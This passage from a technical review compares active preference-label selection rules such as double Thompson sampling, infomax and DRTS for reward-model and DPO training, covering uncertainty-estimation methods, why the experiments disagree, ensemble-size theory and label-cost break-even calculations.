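The same bounds also affect infomax in that experiment. With these bounds, A's chance of beating B could be anywhere from 2% to 98%, an interval 96 percentage points wide, compared with 76 points for A and C. Infomax would therefore choose A and B, the only pair on which the two reward functions agree. The DeepMind version of infomax computes the probability within each reward function before taking the variance. That variance is zero for A and B, so this version would choose a comparison with C.

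Other results from the experiment make it doubtful that independent draws are the whole explanation. MaxMinLCB makes no random draws, yet its average gain after DPO was slightly lower than double Thompson sampling's. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) also draws scores independently, and it did very well. DRTS may be less sensitive to the problem, though, because it takes its second response from the bottom of the ranking. The candidates here included clearly poor responses, and independent draws still put those near the bottom.

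A direct test would be to pick one of the program's 20 existing heads at random for each draw and use that head's scores for all 30 responses. Melikidze and colleagues computed every response and rater score in advance, so the test would need no new text or labels, only another run of the selection loop and new models trained on the resulting pairs. If whole-head draws made double Thompson sampling perform as well as random pairs, the lost links between responses' scores would account for much of its deficit.

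### How well current methods estimate uncertainty

An early study of uncertainty in language reward models is *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving. According to the review in *RewardUQ*, they combined reward models trained with different random seeds on bootstrapped datasets, which are random resamples of the original labels.

*RewardUQ* compares four current methods under the same conditions. Two are ensembles, one with separate heads on a frozen backbone and one with separate low-rank adapters (LoRA) for each member. The third trains a language model with DPO, then applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, just before the output layer. Each dropout pattern gives slightly different implied rewards.

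The fourth method is a Bayesian linear head, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the embedding $z$. Its uncertainty about a response is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where the matrix $H$ records which directions in the embedding space the labeled comparisons have covered. The uncertainty is small for responses that vary in directions with many labels and large for those that vary in directions with few.

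The exact formula for $H$ weights each comparison by $p(1-p)$, the measure of a label's information from the discussion of SEA. The experiment omits this factor to save computation, so it treats every label as carrying the same large amount of information. Where labels outweigh the prior, this makes the estimated standard deviation too small by a factor of 2 if the comparisons were even, and by a factor of about 4.6 if they split 95 to 5. A single multiplier can't correct both errors.

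The researchers built their models on Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tried the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, to limit the computation required. They trained on three preference datasets and tested the models on RewardBench.

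Their main measure treats a prediction as confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. It rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident correct and confident wrong predictions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 60 of those 80 and in 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 60/84 − 5/36, or 0.58.

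The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on the UltraFeedback data. The starting model had an especially clear effect on the two methods that use a fixed embedding. Both improved a lot when they started from a Skywork reward model, but did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods when they started from the general-purpose Qwen models. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

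Given these findings, a poor embedding is probably not the main reason that double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues used the *RewardUQ* implementation of the ensemble and started from a Skywork reward model, the kind of starting model that did better in the comparison.

*RewardUQ* also measured calibration. When a model is well calibrated, responses that it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. For the two Qwen models examined in detail (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), the average calibration error was below 10 percentage points for the predictions and below 1 point for the bounds.

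The small error for the bounds is only limited reassurance, because the measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. A model that always gave an interval from 0% to 100% would have no error at all. The ranking score, by contrast, can reward intervals that are too narrow. With zero-width intervals, the model in the example above would be confident in all 100 predictions and score 0.40. With wider intervals that left it confident in 30 correct predictions and one wrong one, it would score only 0.33, although it would be far more useful for exploration. The researchers limited this problem by considering only settings that met calibration thresholds and then ranking those by score.

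Neither measure tests whether responses' scores rise and fall together. In the example, the score intervals of A and B overlap almost completely, so the ranking score would treat the prediction that A beats B as unconfident, even though both reward functions agree on it. The Bayesian linear head contains the missing information. Replacing $z$ in its formula with the difference between the two embeddings, $z_A - z_B$, gives the uncertainty about the gap between the scores. That uncertainty is close to zero when the embeddings are nearly the same. Testing the uncertainty about gaps would give more information about how these methods would perform with double Thompson sampling.

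### Changing the uncertainty method but not the rule

*RewardUQ* evaluates the uncertainty estimates but doesn't use them to choose comparisons. To find out how much their quality matters, researchers need to change the uncertainty method while keeping the selection rule fixed. None of the four main language-model experiments does this fully. Dwaracherla and colleagues varied the number of ensemble members and saw only marginal gains beyond about ten, but they used the same type of ensemble throughout. Melikidze and colleagues leave other uncertainty methods and ensemble sizes to future work.

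The clearest evidence comes from a simpler problem. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested ordinary Thompson sampling with six kinds of network, including a single network, a plain ensemble, an ensemble with fixed prior networks, a network with dropout, and an epinet. The task had 1,000 possible actions, each described by 100 random numbers, and a small random neural network determined each action's chance of success. Thompson sampling chose 50,000 actions with each kind of network, one at a time, and the results covered 30 random seeds.

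The team also tested the same networks on a separate prediction task. Performance in choosing actions had a correlation of 0.73 (90% interval 0.65 to 0.81) with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21) with the quality of marginal predictions. Joint prediction quality therefore accounts for about half of the variation in performance (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

After the team tuned the networks, most of them made marginal predictions of about the same quality. Because that quality hardly varied, it couldn't explain much of the variation in anything else, so the correlation of −0.01 doesn't mean that marginal predictions are unimportant. A network with very poor marginal predictions would probably also have chosen badly.

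A correlation also doesn't prove that better joint predictions caused the better choices, since the networks differed in other ways. But a second set of experiments on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement-learning tasks, makes the causal explanation more plausible. Dropout and the plain ensemble, whose members differed only in their random starting weights, performed much like a single network. Adding prior networks to the ensemble greatly improved its exploration. On the hardest exploration tasks, only the ensemble with prior networks and the epinet succeeded consistently.

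This is a warning for language-model experiments that rely on random starting weights alone or on dropout. It applies less directly to the ensembles of Dwaracherla and colleagues and of Melikidze and colleagues, because their anchors help keep the heads apart. Asghari and colleagues used prior networks. The epinet's performance was somewhat sensitive to the scale of its prior network, so its spread also has to be about right.

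The bandit and bsuite tasks also differ from choosing responses. The program took one action at a time and received a numerical reward, while a preference label compares two responses. The networks were tiny, and the 1,000 actions stayed the same, whereas every prompt brings new candidates. The results show that the quality of joint uncertainty can have a large effect on Thompson sampling, but not how many preference labels a better ensemble would save.

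### How many members theory requires

Theory is another way to judge whether a ten-member ensemble is good enough. The best-known results concern linear problems, in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the program takes one action per round. As the section on choosing pairs explained, the latest results require at most roughly $d \log T$ members over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants.

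They also replace the bound in Lu and Van Roy's 2017 paper. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* notes that the 2017 paper's proof is incorrect, so the figure of about 930,000 members calculated earlier from its bound is unproven.

The constant in the new theorem is still enormous. The theorem requires at least $2000\,d\ln(T/\delta)$ members, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 128 features, 30,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 3.4 million members. The proof needs this many to ensure that at least a tenth of the members are optimistic at every moment and in every direction, meaning that their random noise in that direction exceeds a set threshold. This guarantee is much stronger than a developer needs in practice, so the rate at which the required number of members grows is more informative than the constant.

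The same paper proves that ensembles with at most $d/2$ members can fail. On some problems, with probability at least one half, their total regret after $n$ rounds is at least $n/4$ for every $n$.

A case with two features and a single member shows how this can happen. Suppose the program can choose any direction on a circle. The member starts with a random arrow and chooses the action in that direction. The observation changes the arrow's length and may reverse it, but provides no information about the perpendicular direction, so the arrow always stays on the same line. If the best action lies mostly off that line, the program can't find it. Similarly, a few members can cover only a few of many possible directions.

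This problem mostly goes away when a language model writes the candidates, because the program has to pick one of those responses and can't choose an arbitrary direction. The responses differ in many features at once, so even a single reward model gets information about directions that its starting weights didn't favor. The proof of failure therefore doesn't show that ten heads are too few for choosing responses.

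The guarantees for large ensembles don't transfer directly either. The theorem assumes that each member is fitted by exact linear regression, with fresh Gaussian noise added to every observation and scaled to match a confidence region. The heads in the language-model experiments have hidden layers and are trained by gradient descent on samples of past labels, mostly without added label noise. It is also unclear which number should count as $d$, since the embedding size, the hidden-layer sizes and the number of trainable weights all differ. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* leaves more complex models as an open question.

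Hwang and Oh's method may be more useful in practice than the exact number of members it requires. It refreshes the members' noise when, for example, the information in some direction has doubled since the last refresh. It keeps all past observations and its best estimate, so only the disagreement between members is new. In their experiments on linear problems, the method used substantially fewer members than existing randomized methods and achieved comparable regret.

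A similar refresh might help a ten-head reward model. Restarting some heads from new random weights and retraining them on the stored labels would give promising responses another chance to be chosen if none of the ten heads ranks them first. The heads are small compared with the backbone, so retraining them should take little compute. The restarted heads would need enough training to fit the existing labels, though, or their disagreement would be mostly noise.

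## Why the experiments disagree

Double Thompson sampling did best in the Gemini Nano experiment of Dwaracherla and colleagues, but worse than random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback, by Melikidze and colleagues. In SEA, by Liu and colleagues, the method's rank depended on the measure. Asghari and colleagues left it out of their Gemma experiment. The four experiments share little beyond the query loop.

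| | Gemini Nano (2024) | SEA (2024) | ActiveUltraFeedback (2026) | Gemma (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 100 from one fixed model | 20 from the current model | 30, one from each of 30 fixed models | 16 from the current model |
| Does the language model learn during collection? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the labels train | The ensemble | The ensemble, and the language model directly | The ensemble, then a new language model or reward model | A reward model that trains the language model, and the ensemble |
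| Measure | Win rate of the best of 100 responses | Win rate of the language model | Benchmark scores | Win rate of the language model |
| Baseline for the saving | Passive sampling | Passive online learning | Random pairs | Offline training |
| Rule behind the saving | Double Thompson sampling | One draw plus variance | DRTS and DeltaUCB | Infomax |
| Reported saving | About 10-fold | 2-fold to 5-fold | At least 6-fold | More than 10-fold |
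| Rater | Reward model, random labels | Reward model, fixed labels | Language model, fixed labels | Reward model, random labels |

### Why the savings can't be ranked

Only the tenfold saving from 2024 came from double Thompson sampling. The other three came from different rules. SEA's saving also includes gains from artificial labels, and the Gemma experiment's includes gains from online learning.

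The reduction in labels also depends on how weak the baseline is. Suppose passive online learning needs a third as many labels as offline training to reach some win rate. SEA needs a half to a fifth as many labels as passive online learning, so it would need only a sixth to a fifteenth as many as offline training, the baseline in the Gemma experiment.

Asghari and colleagues also ran a closer baseline, plain online training, which picks two of the 16 candidates at random. Infomax did better than this baseline, and the main reason is probably its choice of pairs. It also has a larger reward-model head, but they report that such a head did not improve the other schemes. They don't give infomax's saving against plain online training.

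The size of the dataset limits the sixfold saving in labels for ActiveUltraFeedback. When the labels were used for DPO, random pairs never caught up with DRTS, so the saving is the full 60,000 labels divided by 10,000. If the dataset had ended at 30,000 prompts, the same learning curves would have given a saving of at least threefold. When the labels were used to train a reward model instead, the saving was only about 1.5-fold.

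### The aim being scored

One possible reason double Thompson sampling's rank changes is that some experiments score the responses shown to raters and others score the final language model. Liu and colleagues isolated this factor by scoring the same three rules both ways. Double Thompson sampling was the best of the three when they scored the responses shown and the worst when they scored the final model.

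The ActiveUltraFeedback data give a similar result. MaxMin always includes the response that the rater scores highest, so the table calculates regret using the average score of MaxMin's winners, 4.93, as the best available score. The average scores come from Melikidze and colleagues.

| Rule | Average score of the two responses | Regret | Average gain on the four tasks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
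| MaxMinLCB | 4.77 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.72 | 0.21 | 0.023 |
| Random | 4.04 | 0.88 | 0.046 |
| DeltaUCB | 3.41 | 1.52 | 0.120 |
| DRTS | 3.36 | 1.57 | 0.127 |

Among these five rules, those with lower regret produced smaller gains. Double Thompson sampling kept regret low, as Wu and Liu intended. But high regret does not guarantee a good dataset, since Infomax had a regret of 1.51 and gained only 0.016.

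The aim doesn't explain the 2024 result, because Dwaracherla and colleagues scored the final system and double Thompson sampling still came first. However, their system only had to pick the best of 100 responses, whereas the language models in SEA and ActiveUltraFeedback had to write better ones.

### The training that uses the labels

Labels on two good responses may help a reward model choose between them without teaching a language model much. Melikidze and colleagues tested part of this idea by training on the same datasets with three losses. Double Thompson sampling ranked seventh of the nine rules with DPO, fourth with IPO and seventh with SimPO.

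With IPO, double Thompson sampling led random pairs by only 0.005, effectively a tie given the standard deviation of 0.011 across repeated IPO training runs. With SimPO, it trailed by 0.063, about four times the standard deviation of 0.015. The loss clearly matters, but double Thompson sampling did not clearly beat random pairs with any of the three losses. The loss was also not the only training setting that differed between these comparisons.

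Asghari and colleagues also found that the training method matters. When they updated the language model from the labels without a reward model, the best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model. They did not test double Thompson sampling, so this result can't show whether a reward model would improve double Thompson sampling's rank.

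The reward-model results are harder to explain this way. If double Thompson sampling chose good labels for reward models, it should have done well on RewardBench 2, but it scored 0.054 lower than random pairs.

The experiments differ in which reward model they tested. Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated the same ensemble that had chosen the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues discarded their ensemble and trained a new reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet been trained on preferences. Their ensemble used the backbone of a strong reward model and could probably recognize poor responses from early on, so double Thompson sampling rarely selected them. The new reward model therefore had few poor responses to learn from.

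This would explain why labels that helped one reward model did little for another, but neither experiment tests it. Researchers could test it by measuring how well the ActiveUltraFeedback ensemble itself picks the best of the 30 candidates.

### The spread of quality among the candidates

Random pairs are a stronger baseline when the candidates vary widely in quality, as they did in ActiveUltraFeedback. Its models differed in size, and each received a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest, which added variety. In the Gemini Nano experiment, all the candidates came from one model.

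A calculation shows how much the spread could matter. If response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, two random responses differ by $1.13s$ on average and the best two of 30 differ by $0.43s$, so the random gap is about 2.6 times as large. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the average gaps were 0.96 for random pairs and 0.27 for double Thompson sampling, a ratio of 3.5. The maximum score of 5 may explain the higher ratio, because it compresses the differences between the best responses.

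If the candidates varied only a third as much in quality, the average gap for random pairs would fall to 0.32, close to what double Thompson sampling had with all 30 models. Random pairs would then probably lose much of their advantage with DPO. The gap for double Thompson sampling would also shrink, though, so a narrow range of quality might explain a tie but not, by itself, a tenfold saving.

Some results also go against this explanation. In the 2025 pilot by Schneider and colleagues, candidates came from 16 language models, and double Thompson sampling still produced a better reward model than random pairs did. In SEA, all the candidates came from one model, yet double Thompson sampling produced the worst final language model of the three rules.

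Melikidze and colleagues varied the range of candidates while keeping the rule fixed, but only for DRTS. Nobody has reported the same test for double Thompson sampling in any of the four experiments.

### How the rule draws rewards

The Gemini Nano and SEA experiments drew whole ensemble members, while ActiveUltraFeedback drew each response's reward independently. Independent draws can lead double Thompson sampling to compare nearly identical responses, and the only time it did worse than choosing pairs at random, it used independent draws.

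The results for DRTS, MaxMinLCB and the 2025 pilot make it doubtful that independent draws are the main cause. SEA adds to the doubt, because its version drew whole members and still came last of three for the final language model. No experiment changed only the type of draw.

Researchers could use ActiveUltraFeedback's stored responses to test the type of draw and the range of candidates together. They would run double Thompson sampling with each type of draw, once on all 30 models and once on the 15 smallest. The four selection runs would take about 128 GPU hours at the rate of the original run, plus the time to train models on the resulting datasets. Random pairs from the same two candidate sets would be the baselines.

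### Simulated raters and close pairs

All four experiments used simulated raters, so they don't show how double Thompson sampling performs with human raters. This limitation is especially important because the method tends to select close pairs, where small differences between raters can change the label.

The simulated raters treat close pairs very differently. Suppose the reward gap between two good responses is 0.2. The raters in both DeepMind experiments would prefer the better response 55% of the time, and it would take about 270 labels on that pair for the majority to be right with 95% probability. SEA's main rater would always pick the better response, so one label would be enough.

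The amount of noise in the labels probably doesn't explain why double Thompson sampling's rank changes between experiments. It did best with the random rater in the Gemini Nano experiment, but if random labels were its main problem, it should have done best with the deterministic raters in SEA and ActiveUltraFeedback.

Another weakness of deterministic raters is that their mistakes don't average out. If a rater gave longer responses 0.3 extra points on a five-point scale, it would reverse the label on a pair with a true gap of 0.27 whenever the better response was shorter, but not on a pair with a gap of 0.96. A rule that selects close pairs would therefore make the model learn more of the rater's bias, and collecting more labels wouldn't fix this.

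How the rater produces its scores also affects how it handles close pairs. When Melikidze and colleagues had their language-model rater write its scores as whole numbers, 14.7% of the pairs tied. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, removed the ties. Averaging scored 0.833 on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests how raters handle similar answers, compared with 0.729 for taking the most likely digit.

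Published comparisons of simulated and human choices don't report agreement separately for close and clear pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator matched 75.5% of human choices about helpfulness. If half of those pairs were clear and the simulator matched people on 90% of the clear pairs, it would have matched them on only 61% of the close ones. This split is only an illustration, but it shows that a reasonable average can coexist with poor agreement on the pairs that double Thompson sampling selects.

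A rater that scores higher on a benchmark can still give less useful labels. Melikidze and colleagues also tried a Skywork reward model as the rater. It scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the language model they eventually used, but in early experiments the models tuned on its labels were much worse.

Testing with the same rater used in training may also favor double Thompson sampling. In the Gemini Nano experiment, learning the rater's minor tastes raised the win rate. Such tastes matter little for mathematics or following precise instructions, which make up half of the ActiveUltraFeedback tasks. The IPO results for double Thompson sampling fit this explanation, because nearly all the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses.

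Before paying for thousands of human labels on close pairs, a developer could check their reliability by having two people independently label a few hundred pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling. If the two agreed only about half the time, a single label would be very weak evidence of which response most people prefer. For comparison, repeated labels from the Gemini Nano simulator matched 62% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across pairs.

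### When saved labels pay for extra responses

Choosing pairs actively saves labels but requires more responses. Let $c$ be the price of a label, $g$ the cost of generating and scoring one response, $N$ the number of responses generated per label, and $k$ the saving. Passive sampling needs $k$ labels, with two responses each, for every label the active rule needs. The active rule is cheaper if

$$c + Ng < k(c + 2g), \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{g} > \frac{N - 2k}{k - 1}$$

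for $k$ greater than 1. The calculation leaves out the cost of training.

At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the roughly 600 GPU hours that Melikidze and colleagues used to generate 1.8 million responses would cost about $0.001 per response. The table uses this as the assumed cost per response in every experiment. For SEA, it includes 29 responses per label, because SEA also generates 20 candidates for each pair that the ensemble labels.

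| Experiment | Responses per label | Saving | Break-even price of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano, double Thompson sampling | 100 | 10-fold | 0.9 cents |
| SEA, smallest saving | 29 | 2-fold | 2.5 cents |
| SEA, largest saving | 29 | 5-fold | 0.5 cents |
| ActiveUltraFeedback, DPO with DRTS | 30 | 6-fold | 0.4 cents |
| ActiveUltraFeedback, reward model with DRTS | 30 | 1.5-fold | 5.4 cents |

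If we also assume that a human label costs 50 cents, all of these savings easily pay for the extra responses. In the Gemini Nano case, the total cost would be about $15,100 for 30,000 passive labels and $1,800 for 3,000 labels chosen by double Thompson sampling. Tuning would raise the cost of double Thompson sampling to $5,400 for three output scales, or $81,000 for all 45 combinations of settings.

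The result changes if a language model supplies the labels. In ActiveUltraFeedback, scoring a response cost about as much as generating it, so labeling two responses would cost about 0.2 cents. That is below every break-even price in the table, so passive sampling would be cheaper.

Long responses also reduce the advantage. If each response cost 5 cents, for instance because the model reasons at length before answering, the break-even price in the Gemini Nano case would rise to 44 cents. Double Thompson sampling would then cost $16,500 and passive sampling $18,000.

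The Gemma experiment doesn't fit the formula, because both schemes also generate responses for training the language model. Infomax generated about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline training with 200,000 labels needed about 800,000 responses, because each prompt required two for the rater and two more for training. The method of Asghari and colleagues therefore used fewer labels and fewer responses, although much of that saving may come from online learning.

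Active selection also takes more rounds of labeling. At 32 prompts per batch, 3,000 labels require 94 rounds. The rule uses the labels from one round to choose pairs for the next, so each round must wait for the last to finish. If raters take an hour per round, collection lasts about four days. With passive sampling, a developer can send all 30,000 pairs to raters at once.

Generating fewer candidates would reduce computation. With only the five largest and five smallest models, DRTS kept about 80% of its gain while generating a third as many responses. Melikidze and colleagues suggest going further by choosing which models to query before generating any responses.
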